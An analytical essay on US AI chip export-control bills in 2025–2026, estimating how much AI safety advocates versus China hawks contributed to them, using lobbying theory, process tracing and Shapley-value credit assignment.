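In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at the Nvidia partner Megaspeed. According to the article, US authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips.

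On November 12, the day of the resignation, Speaker Johnson told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". Less than a year earlier, Huang had stood outside Johnson's office as the GAIN AI Act failed. Reuters did not quote Johnson endorsing a particular bill, but it listed four that lawmakers were promoting. The fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad.

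The allegations also made Nvidia's past lobbying look worse. Moolenaar called Huang one of the strongest opponents of export controls and said the news "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, supported investigating Huang's influence on chip policy but warned against assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. That night Tim Scott asked Huang to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

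The White House was also in trouble over chips. Senior officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Reuters reported, and lawmakers were criticizing the administration for refusing to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. By the end of the month the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. But Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents also showed the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Lobbying against chip limits, as the White House had done in 2025, would now have been far more embarrassing.

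Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and Trump had vouched for him. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, whose political arm had lobbied for the chip bills, predicted a trade in which Trump would get Huang back and lawmakers would get more control over chips. Such a trade would explain a lot, but no one in the talks has confirmed it.

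On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software can track processors for US government audits. The policy covered only one class of customer, but it was hard to reconcile with the industry coalition's September warning that tracking would make foreigners distrust American products.

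Scott approved adding the three bills to the defense bill on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Huang, who had once claimed there was no evidence of diversion, then acknowledged to the committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks ended his question about the $5 million by asking why Huang was now "for it", which suggests Huang had expressed some support for the new legislation. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

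The timing of Scott's decision suggests that he was responding to the scandal, though he may have been waiting for the measures to be softened. He had not publicly supported them during the months they sat in the Senate package, and he came out for them on the morning he was due to question Huang on national television. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies like the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Political Wire quoted Politico calling Scott's support a significant endorsement, but the quoted passage does not include his reasons.

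Four days later Scott told Fox News he was confident the bills could pass in December. He also wanted tracking equipment on advanced chips to show where they were and which companies were using them, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). The June text of the Chip Security Act would not guarantee such tracking, because it lets the Commerce Department accept inspections instead.

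Congress had not passed a final defense bill by then. Banks was still urging the Senate to act, and on December 8 the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the House bill but no compromise text. The measures could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act had been at the same stage.

### Comparing the two attempts

The table compares the GAIN AI Act's failure with the 2026 package. The 2025 attempt to pass the Chip Security Act ended too early for a useful comparison.

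| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three-bill package, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House | Lobbied against it | No public position in July; defended its own record in September |
| Effect on chip sales | Could have blocked H200 sales that Trump was considering | Main ban covers chips the administration already refuses to export |
| Nvidia | Campaigned against it | Belongs to a group that opposed the Chip Security Act in September; expanded its own tracking in November |
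| Other companies | Microsoft and Amazon in favor | Industry coalition against, Anthropic a notable exception |
| Committee review | Bypassed it in the Senate, as the chip industry complained | House Foreign Affairs approved versions of all three |
| Criminal cases | Singapore case linked to Nvidia chips | Super Micro indictments |
| Scandal | None comparable | Spy allegations from November |
| Safety advocates | Campaigned for it | Campaigned for the Chip Security Act, with lobbyists on all three bills |

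The spy allegations cannot explain the bills' revival, because they came more than seven months after the committee vote on the Chip Security Act and about four months after the Senate package. They did not change the list of measures much either. The three measures in the July package were the ones Scott approved in December, though by then the Overwatch Act also had language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

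The package might have failed without the scandal. When the allegations broke, the bills were still in a proposed amendment that the Senate had not adopted. The full Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act by October 2025, but the act was dropped in the last round of talks. The 2026 package reached the end of that round only after the scandal, and nobody can know how Johnson and Scott would have treated the bills in November if there had been no scandal.

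The White House's stance is the best alternative explanation. It had already changed by July, well before the scandal, and the White House had probably done more than anyone to stop the GAIN AI Act. Industry opposition did not visibly weaken until November. Nvidia and the trade groups failed to keep the Chip Security Act out of Wicker's package, which suggests that they could not defeat a chip measure on their own.

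But the administration may not have changed its mind. It fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have interfered with its plans, then stayed quiet about a package that included a ban it already enforced. If Banks had brought the GAIN AI Act back in the spring of 2026, the White House might well have fought it again. The sponsors therefore deserve some of the credit that seems to belong to a friendlier White House, because they picked a bill it had less reason to oppose.

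Nvidia also had less to lose, since a ban on Blackwells would mainly cost it possible future sales. In 2025 The New York Times had put Nvidia's potential AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. By the second quarter of 2026, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue, Roll Call reported, even though the administration had granted licenses in May. Nvidia later stopped selling those chips and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in one quarter from less advanced products.

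The timing also favored a deal. When the GAIN AI Act failed in December 2025, its sponsors had another year to try again in the same Congress, but by December 2026 they had only a few weeks before the new Congress began and unfinished bills expired. Control of Congress was also about to change hands, so Republicans who wanted credit for a chip law had a strong reason to settle.

The advocates' effort is the hardest of these factors to judge, because they campaigned in both years. Their work was not enough in 2025, even with the hawks, Microsoft and Amazon on the same side. They were better equipped in 2026, when one July filing listed seven lobbyists working on the chip bills and on the risks of superintelligence. The extra lobbying may have helped get the bills into the Senate package or keep them there during the industry's campaign in September. But by then the White House had stopped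 openly fighting the measures and the sponsors were offering a different set of them, so the better result in 2026 is not evidence that the extra lobbying worked.

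## Estimating what would have happened without the advocates

A third view is that China hawks and safety advocates each supplied something the other lacked. The hawks had votes and committee seats, and Transformer noted that Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. The advocates had a design for checking a chip's location and staff with time to defend it. On this view, the design would have stayed in think tank papers if the hawks had not taken it up, and the hawks would have complained about smuggling but had no practical way to find the chips without the advocates.

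This fits both Cotton's 2021 strategy, which proposed export bans but no way to trace chips, and the 2024 IAPS paper, which explained how to trace them but had no sponsor in Congress. But the advocates needed the hawks more than the hawks needed them. A senator looking for a technical design can ask a physicist in the House, a contractor or Google. A think tank that wants a federal law has to go to Congress, where the members most eager to restrict chips in 2025 were mostly China hawks. How much the advocates mattered therefore depends on how easily the hawks could have replaced them.

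### Lobbying as free help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that the usual explanations of lobbying, changing lawmakers' minds or buying their votes, don't account for this. Vote buying also looks implausibly cheap. The paper cites Stratmann's finding that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions. And congressional offices often welcome think tanks and nonprofits that have no campaign money to offer.

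Hall and Deardorff argue that lawmakers are short of time and expertise. A senator cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist works on only a few issues. The lobbyist gives research, political information and labor to senators who already share the lobbyist's goal. Hall and Deardorff call this a subsidy because it helps the senators do more of what they already wanted.

How much an advocate adds to the effort on chips depends on the kind of help. Suppose a senator's aide works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on chips. An advocate saves the aide four hours by writing a speech on chips that the aide was going to write anyway. If the aide divides those four hours among issues as usual, only one goes to chips, so four hours of the advocate's work add one hour to the effort on chips.

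Now suppose the advocate offers an hour of technical work for every hour the aide spends on chips. The aide's 10 hours accomplish as much as 20 did before. Chips have become a better use of time, so the aide might spend 15 hours on them and less time on something else. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. They think most lobbying works this way, because an advocate needs the office to introduce a bill and negotiate with other senators.

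If lobbying mainly subsidizes legislators who already agree, we would expect safety groups to have concentrated on members like Cotton and Moolenaar, ignored opponents and spent little time on the undecided. We would also expect the sponsors to have done more about chips without changing their reasons. The sponsors did keep talking about China, and the groups did offer help, such as IAPS's cost estimates and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's replies to the trade associations. Horizon, which pays its fellows' salaries, also had a fellow in Banks's office, though nobody has shown that the fellow worked on the GAIN AI Act. Lobbying reports do not show whether the groups mostly met allies.

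The advocates may have had influence even though Cotton already wanted chip controls. According to Hall and Deardorff, lobbyists usually have their influence through people who already agree with them. But the advocates' help changed little if Cotton's staff would have done the work anyway, or if somebody else would have offered the same help.

### What would prove influence

Process tracing is a method for judging causes in a single case. The researcher looks for evidence that should exist if an explanation is true and probably would not exist if it were false. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. The table applies them to the claim that safety researchers supplied the Chip Security Act's location rule.

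| Test | What the result means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Passing or failing changes the odds slightly | The bill and the IAPS paper both use the term "location verification" |
| Hoop | Failing rules the claim out, but passing does not prove it | Researchers described the method before the sponsors announced their plans |
| Smoking gun | Passing nearly proves the claim, but failing only weakens it | An advocate sent a sponsor a draft whose unusual wording then appeared in the bill |
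| Doubly decisive | Passing proves the claim and rules out its rivals | The same draft, plus office records showing that staff had no other source for the idea |

The claim passes the hoop test because IAPS published its paper a year before the bill. A claim that safety researchers invented the GAIN AI Act's priority rule does less well on this test, because no earlier proposal from them has been found, though one could exist in a private memo. The political scientist Mahoney points out that when the result of a hoop test is in considerable doubt, it becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, which gives only weak evidence for or against a claim.

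No clear proof of the advocates' influence has appeared for either bill. The strongest evidence would be an email to a sponsor's office in early 2025 containing the phrase "workload verification methods", which two people would be unlikely to choose independently. Even a perfect match between an advocate's draft and any law Congress enacts would show only where the words came from. The sponsors might have found a similar rule elsewhere without that draft.

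The lack of direct proof counts only slightly against the advocates' influence, because lobbyists have reason to keep quiet about successful edits. Green-Lowe, who ran a small safety lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that three congressional offices had accepted the group's changes to their bills, but would not name them because that would be "a serious breach of DC norms". None of those bills was the Chip Security Act, since they all died with the Congress that ended in January 2025. Several offices also invited the group to propose AI safety measures for the fiscal 2026 defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Green-Lowe was appealing for donations and had reason to emphasize successes, but the account makes it plausible that a safety group could have edited a chip bill without anyone announcing it.

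The hawks' case passes its hoop test because Cotton had called for chip bans in 2021. The claim that they did not need the advocates would have a smoking gun if Cotton's or Moolenaar's staff had written a proposal for location checks before the CNAS and IAPS papers came out, but no such proposal has appeared. In a 2019 note on the article, Collier credits Zaks with showing that rival explanations need not exclude each other, so proof that the hawks were already pushing for chip controls would not show that the advocates contributed nothing.

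### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that Congress passes a workable location rule is 50 percent with the hawks alone, 5 percent with the advocates alone, 80 percent with both and zero with neither. The advocates' counterfactual effect is 80 minus 50, or 30 percentage points. The hawks' is 80 minus 5, or 75 points.

The groups' figures add up to 105 points, although the chance of passage is only 80 percent. The total is higher because each figure includes all 25 points that working together adds to what the groups would achieve separately.

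The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this double counting. Each group's value is the average amount it adds when the groups join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The advocates add 5 points if they join first and 30 if they join second, for an average of 17.5. The hawks add 50 if they join first and 75 if second, for an average of 62.5. The two averages add up to 80.

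The result changes a great deal if the hawks had a 75 percent chance on their own.

| | Hawks alone: 50% | Hawks alone: 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance with both groups | 80% | 80% |
| Advocates' counterfactual effect | 30 points | 5 points |
| Hawks' counterfactual effect | 75 points | 75 points |
| Advocates' Shapley value | 17.5 points | 5 points |
| Hawks' Shapley value | 62.5 points | 75 points |

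Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers the Shapley value to counterfactual impact and uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Something similar may have happened with the chip bills. If Foster and IAPS could each have supplied the idea of a location check independently, removing either one would have changed nothing, even though Congress needed to get the idea from someone.

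The Shapley value also depends on how one divides people into groups, as Sempere acknowledges. Suppose the hawks in the first example are really two groups, sponsors and committee leaders, and neither adds anything without the other. The advocates' Shapley value drops from 17.5 points to about 13.3, even though their actions and their counterfactual effect of 30 points are unchanged. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but the counterfactual effect better measures what would have happened without the advocates.

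### Who else could have supplied the design

Foster is the most obvious substitute, since he knew chip design and announced his plan before Cotton introduced a bill. If he did not need the safety researchers, their absence might not have delayed the bills.

But Foster was in contact with the safety movement. In February 2025, about three months before his plan became public, he spent half an hour at a Capitol Hill event where student AI safety groups demonstrated AI risks, according to Green-Lowe, whose organization arranged it. Nothing indicates that the exhibits covered chip tracking. Still, without safety advocates, Foster might also have been less interested.

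CSIS would have been a less reliable substitute for the advocates, because it preferred more investigators to a hardware mandate and might have steered Congress toward a larger budget for BIS.

A contractor such as GeoComply could have produced something closer to the actual bill. After BIS asked for technical proposals in October 2023, RAND published its report within about three months and IAPS published its location paper within about seven. At that pace, a contractor that started when DeepSeek alarmed Congress in January 2025 would have finished a design between April and August of that year. But RAND and IAPS employed people who already knew the subject, so a newcomer might have needed until early 2026.

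The bill might still have succeeded after a delay of that length. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not vote on the Chip Security Act until March 2026, so a bill introduced the previous fall could still have been ready. But it would have had less time to attract cosponsors, and it might have reached the committee with provisions that the industry disliked, which the sponsors used the summer of 2025 to remove.

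Because there were substitutes for the safety advocates, it is easier to defend an estimate above 50 percent than one below it for the chance that the China hawks would have produced a bill on their own. Those substitutes were more likely to produce some rule against chip diversion than one that relied on signals from the chip.

### Agenda, text, timing and passage

Congress would almost certainly have taken up chip exports in 2025 even without the safety groups. DeepSeek, smuggling and the H20 decision gave the hawks plenty of reasons to act. In November 2026, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* that "pretty much every US lawmaker agrees" that such sales are bad. Wilkins criticizes that consensus and has no reason to flatter the hawks, but the article came out after the Nvidia spy allegations, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought in early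 2025.

The answer also depends on when we imagine the advocates disappearing. If they vanish in January 2025, the 2022 chip controls are already in place and chips are already being smuggled. If Open Philanthropy had never funded the Georgetown center, those controls might have been different, and so might the problem Congress faced in 2025. Advocates who want credit for the whole history of chip controls can reasonably choose the earlier date, but they can't learn much from it about the value of their recent lobbying.

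The advocates probably had their largest effect on the text of the Chip Security Act, and that effect shrank as members revised the bill. The first versions depended on a workable way to check chips' locations, which researchers had described in detail. The later versions also accept audits, such as counting chips in person, which anyone could have suggested without research on signal delays. The researchers' design will have little practical effect if the Commerce Department relies on inspections, but much more if it requires location signals. The advocates probably had almost no effect on the text of the GAIN AI Act.

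Safety groups had little control over timing, which Green-Lowe admitted was true of Congress in general, but they could prepare for an opportunity. Green-Lowe thought the movement had wasted one in spring 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress but safety groups had neither a concrete proposal nor a network to promote it. When the Nvidia scandal broke in November 2026, a committee had already approved the Chip Security Act.

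The hawks and their allies were also ready to use the scandal. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China could exploit. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment". The advocates' preparation probably saved time only to the extent that the sponsors' bill would have been less finished without it.

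Passage depended mostly on people the advocates could not replace, including the president, Johnson and Scott. The GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 despite the advocates' support, so they had no effect on that bill's outcome. For the 2026 package, they more plausibly raised the chance of passage by a few percentage points than by 30. The Chip Security Act had unanimous support in committee, and the White House had stopped openly fighting chip measures, so lobbyists had little left to do, except perhaps to resist the industry's campaign in September.

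### Possible costs of the alliance

Critics on the left accuse the safety movement of worsening the rivalry between the United States and China. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, charged that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the Biden White House to promote a hawkish agenda and present AI as an arms race. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, acknowledged a conflict between two of the movement's goals, making AI safe and preventing a war between great powers.

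According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, experts in 2021 and 2022 worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. That worry became a concern about China in particular, and then a policy of helping American companies build powerful AI first while slowing China down. If this is right, advocates who wanted caution helped justify an AI race with China.

People inside the movement had similar worries. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a forum member described writing to the Center for AI Safety to complain that its August 2023 newsletter encouraged a "conflict-oriented mindset". Two years later, the Action Fund compared AI chips to F-35 fighters. Another forum user, AlesZiegler, doubted that keeping chips from China was good for humanity and found the usual arguments for it unconvincing.

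One defense of the advocates is that the hawks would have pursued the rivalry anyway. This is reasonable, but it also limits the credit the advocates can claim. If they raised the chance of a location rule by only 5 percentage points, they bear little responsibility for any harm the rule does to relations with Beijing, but they bear much more if they raised it by 30. Critics have a similar problem when they call the advocates irrelevant to the bills but also blame them for the consequences.

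A location check is also less hostile than a ban, and could someday help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Green-Lowe argued that such an agreement would be easier to negotiate if the United States showed it took AI safety seriously, and that both countries would lose if either built a superintelligence nobody could control. But Green-Lowe was defending safety rules for American developers, and the Chip Security Act contains no such rules. China's government has more reason to see the Act as an attempt to hold China back than as a sign of American caution.

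The benefits of that attempt are uncertain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. They could still delay it, which is what many supporters want. The shorter the delay, the harder it is for a safety advocate to justify worse relations with China, which would have to sign any treaty.

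Critics on the right make nearly the opposite complaint. A commentary from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation said the effective altruists' approach would leave "America weaker and China stronger". Nvidia's campaign against "doomers" appealed to the same suspicion. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, replies that the movement's requests would cost the United States very little. It guesses that location verification and outside safety audits together might add "another 1%" to the cost of the safety bills already under discussion.

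The chip bills may have protected the advocates from this attack more than they provoked it, because a measure by Cotton or Banks is hard to portray as a gift to China. AI safety also continued to draw support from both parties. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their AI bill.

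But support from the right can make the first problem worse. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) described the "America First AI Policy" of Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger safeguards on AI. Safety advocates who hope that American and Chinese researchers will cooperate would have reason to dislike visa restrictions, even if an ally on chips proposes them.

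The alliance may also have drawn money and attention away from other safety proposals. Green-Lowe complained that when Congress debated AI, it mostly considered voluntary standards, subsidies and export controls, none of which would stop an American company from building a dangerous system. The Center for AI Policy wanted mandatory safety audits for the most advanced models. In 2025 it could not raise enough from its usual donors and warned that it would close within 30 days, while other safety groups were paying lobbyists to work on chips. This does not show that the chip campaign caused the shortfall, and a donor could reasonably have preferred bills that already had powerful sponsors.
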